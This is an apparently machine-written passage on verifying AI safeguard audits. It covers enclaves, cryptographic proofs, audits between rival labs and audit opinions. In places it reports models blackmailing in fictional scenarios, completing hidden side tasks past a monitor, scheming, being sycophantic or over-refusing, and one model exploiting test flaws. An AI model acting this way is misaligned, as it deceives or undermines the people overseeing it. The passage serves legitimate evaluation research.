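Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its public GPT-5 report: further details and specific language of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But without the checklist's exact wording, readers can't look for loose qualifiers themselves and have to rely on METR, which had seen OpenAI's answers.

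A redacted document works best when the visible part is enough to answer the question. For Claim C, the auditor only needs to know whether both endpoints use the same thresholds, not what the thresholds are. The company could black out the contents of both configuration files and leave their digests visible. Changing a threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 completely changes the file's digest, so matching digests mean matching files. However, a dishonest company could print the same digest on two different documents.

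The auditor could avoid this by having a security firm that both sides trust compute the digests. The firm could compare 20 randomly chosen public servers with the audit server. If 16% of the public servers ran a different configuration, this check would find at least one of them about 97% of the time, whereas the auditor's 400 queries had only about an 8% chance of revealing a routing fault that affected 16% of requests. Even if all 20 servers matched, up to 14% of the public servers could still differ, at 95% confidence.

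The result is reliable only if the firm chooses the servers itself, confirms that the running software loads the files being checked, and makes sure those files include the filters and routing rules as well as the model. The firm also becomes another holder of the company's secrets, which is a real drawback for the company.

### Enclaves and hardware attestation

A program in secure hardware can do some of the intermediary's work. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. Even the machine's operator should be unable to read the data inside or change the program while it runs. The auditor uses hardware attestation to check which program that is:

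1. The hardware computes a digest of the program as it loads, called a measurement.
2. It signs a report that contains this measurement, using a key tied to the hardware. The program can add a digest of its own results to the report.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expected.

If the program is public and always builds to the same file, the auditor can compute the expected measurement independently. If the program is secret, the auditor has to get the measurement from the company. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the auditor then knows only that a program with that measurement is running, not what the program does.

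This may be enough for Claim C. If the public servers and the audit server all report the same measurements, they are running the same thing, even if the auditor doesn't know what it is. For Claim B, the auditor needs to know how well the monitor works, which a digest doesn't show.

Attestation also depends on physical security. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to tap the connection to the computer's memory and extract the signing keys. An attacker with the keys can forge reports. A company that hosts the enclave in its own building would have a motive and an opportunity to do this. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider, because cloud providers tightly control their data centres. Several large cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so a neutral one could be hard to find.

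### Running the audit inside an enclave

Imamura's attestable audit is a way to learn something about a secret program's properties. It has four steps:

1. The company puts its source code into an enclave that runs a public build program. The signed report links the digest of the source code to the measurement of the finished program.
2. The company puts the same source code into an enclave that runs public audit tools. The signed report links the digest of the source code to the tools' settings and their verdicts.
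3. The machine that runs the finished program attests to its measurement.
4. The auditor checks that the digests and measurements match from one report to the next.

The auditor gets the results of checks on the code without seeing the code itself. Imamura has built a small part of this, a prototype that runs a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit on a Python script in an Intel SGX enclave and produces a signed report of the results. The prototype doesn't connect that report to a running product.

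The version that would matter most for AI audits is only a sketch. An enclave with a graphics processor would test secret model weights on a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), and sign the score together with the weights' digest. A public inference server, running open-source code in another enclave, would then report the digest of the weights it had loaded. Imamura works for a confidential-computing company and probably has an interest in the technology's success, but the paper is clear about which parts exist.

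Imamura also warns that a company can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If a weak monitor has a 5% chance of passing on any one randomly chosen test set, a company that tries 20 sets has about a 64% chance of at least one pass, even though each signed report would be genuine. The contract should therefore fix the tools, the settings and the number of runs in advance, and the auditor should choose the test set.

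Evaluators who want to study a model's internal computations need more than a verdict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture for them. The weights stay inside secure hardware, and evaluators request analyses through a standard interface that doesn't reveal the raw weights. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave, to protect the company from an evaluator who might try to extract the model one result at a time. The hardware is ready for production, according to the paper, but the evaluation interface still has to be built and tested.

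Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, described similar access as "de facto white-box", meaning the evaluator can run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters. They preferred on-site evaluation but thought it unfeasible at the time, so they combined technical protections such as enclaves with non-disclosure agreements and other contracts. OpenAI's embedded assessments suggest that on-site work has since become more realistic.

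A fixed program can't easily judge documents such as meeting minutes or incident reports, so some researchers propose running a language model inside an enclave to judge them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's safety committee approved a launch before it saw the red-teaming results. The auditor and the company sign a plan that names the model, its exact instructions, the documents it will read and the output it may release. The enclave runs only that plan. If the permitted output is a single yes or no, each run reveals at most one bit of information about the documents.

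The model should have public weights, so that both sides can inspect it. But the company can then test wording on its own copy until it finds some that fools the model, and insert that wording into the minutes. It could also leave out an embarrassing document, and the enclave can't detect the omission. An auditor with some access to the company's own records would have to check that the set of documents is complete. A public prototype can run example plans in a real enclave, but it is a demonstration and not yet a tool for live audits.

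### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind auditor holds a red ball and a green ball. The company claims that the balls have different colours but won't reveal which is red. The auditor puts them behind their back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. The company then has to say whether the auditor swapped them. If the balls were identical, the company could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

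To use such a proof for an AI model, the company first publishes a digest of its secret weights. It then rewrites the model's computation as a very long list of arithmetic equations and produces a proof that some set of weights with that digest satisfies all of them for a given input and output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker or host, although some of the most efficient proof systems first need a trusted setup by several parties.

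The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation they require. Imamura argues that they are impractical for large audits because this amount grows with the complexity of the computation being proved, whereas an enclave slows an ordinary program by a roughly constant factor. The argument is about how the work grows and doesn't include timings for a large language model. Newer systems can prove the result of an ordinary program without engineers writing the equations by hand, but they still require a lot of computation.

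*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures the speed of a different method, homomorphic encryption, on a much smaller task. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers and is the basis of private information retrieval. The paper uses it to let an outside service score an AI agent's planned actions without reading the user's data. Each score compares one list of 256 numbers with 16 others and takes 0.176 seconds on average. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so this timing doesn't apply to running one. The user decrypts the score, so the method protects the user's privacy but proves nothing to the outside service.

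### Letting the company do most of the evaluation

Interactive proofs of proximity address a different problem, the amount of work needed to evaluate many answers. The company evaluates a large sample and the auditor rechecks a small random part of it. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) work out how much each side has to do. They offer theorems and protocols, but not a finished auditing system.

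Suppose the invented company claims that its filters wrongly block 20% of legitimate security questions. The two sides agree that a true rate of up to 22% is acceptable and one above 27% is not. The gap between these rates, *g*, is 0.05. In the simplest version of the method, spot-checking:

1. The auditor collects on the order of 1/*g*² fresh questions, or 400, and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs and grades all 400 and returns a verdict for each.
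3. The auditor checks that the share of blocked questions is consistent with the claim.
4. The auditor picks on the order of 1/*g* of the questions at random, or 20, runs and grades them itself, and rejects the claim if any verdict differs.

If the true rate is 27%, the filters will block about 108 of the 400 questions. To report 22%, or 88 questions, the company has to falsify 20 verdicts. It has to send all 400 verdicts before it learns which ones the auditor will recheck. If the auditor rechecks 20 at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false verdict. With 55 rechecks, the chance is 95%.

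The figures of 400 and 20 leave out constants that matter in practice. A company whose true rate is exactly 22% would have more than 88 of the 400 questions blocked almost half the time by chance, so a cut-off at 22% would be unfair. Couteau and colleagues put the cut-off in the middle of the gap, at 24.5%, and set the sample size for their main protocol at 8 ln(2/δ)/*g*², where the chance of a wrong decision is at most 2δ. To limit that chance to 5%, the spot-checking version needs about 14,000 questions and 300 rechecks.

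An auditor working alone would need about 2,950 evaluations under the same kind of bound. The company's help cuts that number by about nine-tenths, but the company does nearly five times as much work as the auditor would have done alone. If each answer takes five minutes to grade, the company needs about 1,170 hours.

The auditor also has to collect all the fresh questions itself, even though it evaluates only a few. If the true rate is 27%, a dishonest company can send exactly the messages an honest company with a rate of 22% would send. The auditor can tell the two rates apart only by using its own data, which takes on the order of 1/*g*² samples. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of discussion with the company can reduce this number, as long as the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%.

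To check a claim of zero failures, the auditor needs only on the order of 1/*g* samples and can check them all without the company's help. With *g* = 0.01 and a 5% risk of error, the formula gives 300 answers without a failure, about the same as for Claim A. An interactive proof would therefore do little to reduce the hypothetical auditor's work on Claim A.

Synthetic questions require less work. If a public program generates the questions from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only on the order of 1/*g* of them. The two sides can fix the model and the claims, then take the random numbers from a later lottery draw, so neither can choose a favourable sample. Many auditors can reuse the company's work on that sample. A sample about twice as large can cover 100 claims instead of one.

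The result then applies only to synthetic questions. If the synthetic and real distributions differ by at most 1% (in total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability of any event), an overall rate can be off by at most one percentage point. But for the rate within a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic questions, the error bound is 50 points. Claims about rare kinds of request therefore need real data, or a generator that produces those requests directly.

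### When the two sides grade answers differently

When people grade the answers, even an honest company's verdicts will sometimes differ from the auditor's, so the auditor can't reject the claim at the first mismatch. Let κ be the largest average disagreement the two sides expect. This disagreement can make an honest company look worse by up to κ and can conceal up to κ of a dishonest company's error, so the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2κ.

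In this version, the company first states a total for the whole sample. It then states a total for each half before learning which half the auditor will examine. The two sides repeat this on the chosen half until one answer remains, which takes up to nine steps for 400 answers. The auditor grades that answer, repeats the process with other random answers, and accepts the claim if there are few enough mismatches.

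The next table gives the number of evaluations for *g* = 0.05, again without constants.

| Answers on which the graders disagree | Usable gap | Company's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 400 | 20 |
| 1% | 3 points | 1,111 | 56 |
| 2% | 1 point | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5% or more | None | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Two experts judging borderline cyber requests could easily disagree on more than 2.5% of the answers. The company and the auditor could agree on a wider gap, since a gap of 10 points allows disagreement of up to 5%, but the result would be less precise. They could also grade practice answers together and clarify the policy before the audit. The auditor needs such a trial anyway, because the protocol assumes a limit on disagreement and doesn't check that the limit holds. Even when the claim passes, the certified rate is the one the company's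 graders would measure, and the auditor's graders might measure a slightly different one.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a company uses an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to show that version 7 of its output monitor caught 9,500 of 10,000 violating answers. The auditor can then trust that calculation, but the public may be using version 8, or version 7 with a different threshold. To connect the result to the public system, the auditor needs either attestation from the public servers or an intermediary who checks them, plus regular queries from ordinary accounts. A proof about one server also can't show that the company isn't running an unprotected model on another.

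Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed throughout the audit, so their guarantee doesn't hold if the company changes the model after learning the test questions.

A proof is just as valid for an easy test set as for a hard one, so the auditor also has to examine how the company chose the requests and what counted as a violation.

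## When the auditor and the audited company are competitors

The company in the invented audit refused to show its configuration files because an attacker could use them. If the auditor also sold AI systems, the company would have another reason to refuse, since the auditor could use the files to improve its own product. But rival developers are among the few organisations with the staff, tests and computing power to examine a frontier system thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025.

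### What each side can gain or lose

A company audited by a rival risks losing customers as well as secrets. In the invented audit, the output monitor caught only 82.5% of violating answers about large-scale scanning, and a rival's sales staff could quote that figure to customers. The company can protect itself without refusing the audit by restricting the scope to an older model, approving queries slowly, or calling an awkward document a trade secret. Any of these measures may be justified, but the auditor often can't tell whether they are.

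The auditing company gains if its rival looks unsafe. It could choose requests it expects the rival to handle badly, or count borderline answers as violations. Counting just one of the 299 clean answers as a violation would change the result for Claim A, raising the upper bound from just under 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor also learns how the other company arranges its filters and writes its policies, and even honest engineers will remember good ideas when they return to their own product.

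Rivalry can also make an auditor too lenient. Two companies that audit each other may both withhold criticism because they fear retaliation, or because a scandal could lead to stricter regulation that hurts them both. Readers therefore can't correct for a rival's bias by assuming that it always exaggerates problems.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

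| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers against written criteria |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and coordinating tools |

When Anthropic released a model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three developers with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between such copying and standard industry practice.

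The figures give only weak support for limiting an auditor's queries. The hypothetical auditor's 1,000 queries are less than 1% of the number of exchanges in the smallest campaign. The campaigns also averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a company trying to copy a model can stay under a limit of 1,000 by opening more accounts. A rival auditor probably learns more from grey-box access than from ordinary queries, because 200 monitor decisions with the monitor's reasoning would show how the company classifies dangerous requests.

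An audit can also look like an attempt to copy the model. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, and an auditor who sends hundreds of similar requests about malware fits part of that description. The company could flag the auditor's accounts, including those the auditor keeps secret from it to check the public system. A third party could hold a sealed list of those accounts and, if the company's security team asks about a suspicious account, confirm that it belongs to the auditor.

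### The exercise of June and July 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
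|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Example of the scale | About 1,250 long conversations, based on 250 starting prompts | 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times |
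| Comparison | The same tests on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | The same tests on the four OpenAI models |

Both companies used the public API, and each relaxed some of its external filters so the filters wouldn't interfere with the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models without their full safeguards, and Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings won't apply to ChatGPT.

The exercise required far more queries than the hypothetical audit. If Anthropic held 1,250 conversations with each model, as seems likely, it collected about 26,000 answers per model, or 104,000 from the four OpenAI models. That approaches the 150,000 exchanges it later attributed to DeepSeek, although conversations about blackmail and delusions are probably less useful for training a rival product than examples of good code.

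### What the two companies found

The models are now old, but the findings show that rivals could report favourable results about each other. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models, or better. All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful tasks, including planning terrorist attacks and making drugs, often after just a simple direct request.

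In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic modified the scenarios for these two models, so it cautions against comparing their rates with those of other models. o3 also had the worst results for excessive refusal, with high scores in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3, and clearly better than OpenAI's other models, at following system instructions that conflicted with a user's requests. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of keeping a password secret. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models in the scheming scenarios.

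Both companies published results that favoured a competitor, which is some evidence of good faith. A favourable finding from a rival is also more convincing than the same finding from the company itself. But both had agreed to publish, and each knew that the other would soon release its own results, so neither could easily have written a one-sided report.

### Errors and limits

Some of Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and it made OpenAI's models call tools by writing special tags in ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's standard method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues are almost certain that their setup caused these errors. They don't think the errors substantially changed the results on misuse or sycophancy, but the errors complicate the tests of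 deception and self-preservation.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic used OpenAI's standard method for tool calls, and Anthropic's software discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded much more often, which would make them look more dangerous, but most of the difference reflected how well the models could work under those conditions.

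OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes in the other direction. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to hide discriminatory motives from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader correctly recorded a pass. Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully, and the grader recorded a failure. After checking many of these results by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

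Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as a judge and hid the name of the model under test, though some models identified themselves in their answers. Hiding the name removes the most obvious source of favouritism but leaves differences in style, and OpenAI's grader shows how much those can matter.

A company's own tests can also favour its rival. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its smaller reasoning models, and human red-teamers found the prompts about conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's models. Claude may have different weaknesses that these tests would miss. Anthropic likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. Nobody knows whether this advantage for the rival outweighs the disadvantage of unfamiliar software, which is a good reason to avoid precise rankings, as both companies did.

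The access was also unequal. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted parts of it in its report. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a leading OpenAI model, because Anthropic's software didn't work with the necessary API. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which wasn't available during the tests, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Both companies pointed to improvements in their new models that their rival had not checked.

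The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings, but the cooperation didn't prevent a dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that this happened shortly after the tests and that Anthropic alleged OpenAI had breached its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic who took part in the tests, still hoped such tests would become regular.

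### Plans for another round in 2026

Neither company appears to have published a second exercise. They discussed one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). Early that year, the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and hidden dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

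It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed their cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as continuing. But SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* describes talks from earlier in the year, and cites a person familiar with them who didn't know whether the companies had concluded the deal before the Hugging Face attack in July. Both companies declined to comment.

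A tester's promise not to keep data would address the audited company's fear of copying, but it would leave the tester without evidence if that company disputed a finding. A third party could prevent this by keeping a sealed copy of the conversations.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, proposed a broader version in September 2026, in which rival AI labs would review each other's models before release. This would catch problems earlier, but it would also show competitors what each lab is about to release and when. MiniMax's reaction to the new Claude model suggests how quickly a rival can use such information.

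### Competition law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust law. After he called for the industry to slow down together and several rivals agreed, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paid subscribers across the United States. The subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions, but not to a company slowing its own development for safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

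Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public more confidence in its safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

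The lawsuit is about the pace of development and doesn't settle whether rivals may audit each other. An audit that leaves each company free to decide what to release seems easier to defend than an agreement to slow down. The risk would be greater if the contract let one company delay the other's launch, or if the testers exchanged prices and product plans. The companies can keep those subjects out of the audit and decide separately how to respond to the findings.

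### When silence is bad news

A rival may ask for evidence that the company would rather not disclose. Economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when a company withholds information. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if companies can prove their quality at no cost, all but the worst will do so.

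Suppose equal numbers of AI companies have strong, medium and weak safeguards. A customer would pay $100,000 a year for a system with strong safeguards, $50,000 for medium and $30,000 for weak. If no company discloses how strong its safeguards are, customers can't tell the systems apart and pay the average, $60,000.

1. The strong companies can get $100,000 by proving their grade, so they do.
2. Customers now know that a silent company is medium or weak, and pay it the average of those two, $40,000.
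3. The medium companies can get $50,000 by proving their grade, so they do too.
4. Only the weak companies are left, and customers pay them $30,000 whether they speak or not.

Economists call this unravelling. Three of the assumptions behind it often fail in AI audits, so an auditor can't treat every refusal as an admission of weakness.

Proving a grade can reveal secrets that help competitors. Suppose this costs the company $30,000. A strong company still discloses, because it keeps $70,000, more than the $60,000 it would get if every company stayed silent. A medium company stays silent, because it would keep only $20,000 by disclosing, and customers would pay it $30,000 even if they thought it was weak. Customers then pay every silent company $40,000, and medium companies lose money because customers can't tell them from weak ones. If disclosure cost more than $70,000, even a strong company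 would stay silent.

A company may also be unable to prove its claim. If companies of all three grades can announce that their safeguards are strong, customers have no reason to believe any of them and go on paying $60,000. An audit can solve this problem by checking the claim, but only if customers trust the auditor. They may not believe a critical report from a competitor, or a positive one if the competitor expects a favour in return.

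Finally, outsiders may not know whether the company has the information. Ronald Dye studied this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of the companies have never measured their safeguards and can't prove it. Of 60 companies, 30 have no results, and the other 30 include 10 of each grade. The 10 strong companies that know their grade disclose it. The silent group then consists of the 30 companies without results, which are worth $60,000 on average, and 10 medium and 10 weak companies. Customers pay them

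(30 × $60,000 + 10 × $50,000 + 10 × $30,000) / 50 = $52,000

A medium company would get $50,000 by disclosing and $52,000 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it apart from the companies that don't know. A weak company gains more from silence, because it would get only $30,000 by disclosing.

An AI company can exploit this uncertainty by not running a test whose result it fears, or by not saying that it has run one. The auditor should therefore ask the company to state in writing whether the information exists, separately from whether it will share it. "We have never measured the monitor's recall" and "we have measured it but won't tell you" are different findings. Neither proves that the monitor is bad, since the company may have a real secret to protect.

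### Arrangements that reduce the problem

The contract can reduce both the company's reasons for withholding and the auditor's chances to exploit its position.

| Arrangement | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal audits | One-sided attacks | Lenient audits on both sides; two companies learn secrets instead of one |
| A neutral body runs the rival's tests | The rival's access to answers and control over grading | Bias in the choice of tests |
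| Separate staff, barred from product work | The flow of secrets into the rival's product | Their employer still gains from bad findings |
| Tests and grading rules fixed in advance | Choosing tests or standards after seeing the results | Weaknesses that only an adaptive search would find |
| Right of reply | Mistakes caused by unfamiliarity with the system | Delay, and pressure to soften the report |
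| Logged refusals | Quiet withholding | Doubt about whether each refusal was justified |

Having a neutral body run the tests probably helps most. The rival writes the requests and grading rules and gives them to the neutral body under seal. The neutral body sends the requests to the audited system, has its own experts grade the answers, and gives the rival only the totals. This lets the rival contribute its expertise without receiving the monitor's reasoning or a collection of answers it could train on.

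In the example with three grades, this could also restore disclosure. If a neutral body reduced the cost from $30,000 to $5,000, a medium company would keep $45,000 by disclosing, more than the $40,000 it would get by staying silent with the weak companies. It would therefore disclose, leaving only the weak companies silent.

Anthropic has made part of this possible by working to publicly release SHADE-Arena and other test materials, which it considers easier to expand than direct cooperation between companies. But developers can train their models on published tests, so a neutral body also needs requests that no developer has seen.

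Gray Swan, a startup that compares competing developers' models, is closer to neutral than another developer would be. It pays for its public assessments and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it assesses. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was still the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership led to lenient treatment.

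If a rival has to grade the answers, the contract can limit its discretion. Suppose the hypothetical auditor sells a similar product. A neutral party could mix the 299 answers for Claim A with answers from the auditor's own system, remove anything that identifies the source, and have both the auditor's experts and a neutral expert grade them. If the auditor's experts are stricter than the neutral expert only on the other company's answers, they are probably recognising and penalising a competitor. A smaller sample of borderline answers would test this better than hundreds of plain refusals, which leave little room for disagreement.

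It is harder to check that the auditor keeps its testers separate from its product staff. The contract can bar the testers from working on competing safeguards for a year and forbid product managers to read their notes, but the audited company mostly has to rely on a written assurance that the auditor follows these rules. Secure hardware could reduce what the testers see.

The right of reply would have helped in 2025, because OpenAI's engineers could have recognised the faulty tool calls and Anthropic's could have pointed out the misgraded refusals. A fixed period of ten working days would give the company time to find such mistakes. The auditor should correct any errors and publish the reply next to its findings, without giving the company a veto.

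### Whether rivals should audit each other

The best argument for using rivals as auditors is their skill. Bowman and colleagues note that much of the work on testing alignment takes place inside AI companies, which publish it late or not at all. A rival's engineers have faced similar problems with their own models and may recognise an evasive answer that an outsider would accept. A large developer can also refuse bad terms more easily than a small evaluator, and two developers that want to test each other's models can bargain as equals. Outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

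The case for using a competitor as an auditor is strongest when it is searching for failures. A competitor has a strong incentive to search hard, and a neutral party can replay a jailbreak to check whether it works, so the finder's motive hardly matters. A failure rate is harder to verify because it depends on many small choices about sampling and grading, and nobody can confirm it by replaying one conversation. If a rival with enough time and access finds no jailbreak, that is also useful evidence, unless the two companies have a reason to go easy on each other.

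The case against using rivals as auditors is strongest when the audit needs deep access. According to ITPro, OpenAI's outside assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and details of its monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. None of these assessors competes with OpenAI in selling frontier models. A company is unlikely to give a competitor all of that, and would have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both considered their 2025 exercise worthwhile, but Anthropic still expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its safety testing.

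The invented company could use a neutral auditor for Claims A, B and C and give a rival a separate allowance to look for jailbreaks from ordinary accounts. The rival would send each successful attack to the neutral auditor, who would replay it and keep the evidence. The rival wouldn't need to see the filters' decisions or the configuration files.

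## Writing the audit opinion

At the end of the invented audit, the auditor has results on three claims and a large set of confidential logs, and the company would like something favourable to quote to its customers. The audit opinion is the public document that gives the auditor's conclusion on each claim, how confident the auditor is in that conclusion, and the conclusion's limits. Most readers will never see the evidence, so the auditor has to explain in the opinion how far they can rely on the conclusions.

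### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions on a company's accounts by asking whether a problem is material (large enough to change a reader's decision) and whether it is pervasive (affecting the accounts as a whole).

| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | When it might fit the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The evidence supports all three claims as written |
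| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a named problem, or a named area the auditor couldn't check | Claims A and B hold, but the company refused the evidence that would settle Claim C |
| Adverse | The accounts are materially wrong, and the problem is pervasive | The audit endpoint had stricter filters than the public one, so Claim C is false and the other results don't describe the public system |
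| Disclaimer | The auditor lacked evidence on something that could affect the accounts as a whole, so it gives no opinion | The company rejected most of the queries, or supplied a faulty version |

A single label for the whole audit can mislead. Suppose 7 of 300 prohibited requests had got through, refuting Claim A, while Claims B and C held. Because the problem is limited to one claim, the auditor might call the opinion "qualified". That sounds like a minor reservation, but Claim A is probably the claim customers care about most. The auditor should therefore give a conclusion on each claim and treat the overall label as a summary.

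The four labels also don't fit an undecided result well. With one to six failures in 300, the auditor has neither confirmed Claim A nor shown it to be false, so an adverse conclusion would be unfair to the company. A disclaimer on that claim is the closest fit, but the auditor should still publish the failure rate and its interval.

Apollo Research's list of its own assessments, *Scheming research*, contains something close to a real disclaimer. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" but omits the reason, which was a lack of time. A reader who doesn't know the reason could suspect that Anthropic had refused access or that Apollo Research had found something alarming. AI auditors should explain their disclaimers, as financial auditors are required to do.

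Other entries on the list use a weaker conclusion. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a much greater risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. Similarly, accountants who review accounts without fully auditing them report only that they noticed nothing wrong. How reassuring such a conclusion is depends on how hard the evaluator looked and how safe the comparison models were. One comparison model for GPT-5.5 was GPT-5.3-Codex, which had outperformed humans on Apollo Research's tests of sabotaging AI research. Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases were 5% riskier than the one before, none would look substantially worse than its predecessor, but the last would be about 63% riskier than the original.

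### What a reader needs

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For an audit of safeguards with limited queries, a reader needs at least:

- the exact claim, including the class of requests and the number of attempts;
- the configuration and the dates of the tests;
- the access the auditor had, and the access the company refused;
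- the number of queries used, rejected and excluded;
- the result, with its interval;
- each fact that rests on the company's word;
- what the company redacted, and how this weakens the conclusion;
- the date or event that ends the opinion's validity.

OpenAI would add the evaluator's checks for distorted results. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only one of these numbers wouldn't know how much the estimate depended on the reviewers' judgement. In the invented audit, the comparable facts are the request that timed out and the number of answers the two experts disagreed on.

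The auditor also has to state in the report when a result is only a lower bound. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Similarly, if an auditor is still finding new jailbreaks when the budget runs out, the number found is a lower bound.

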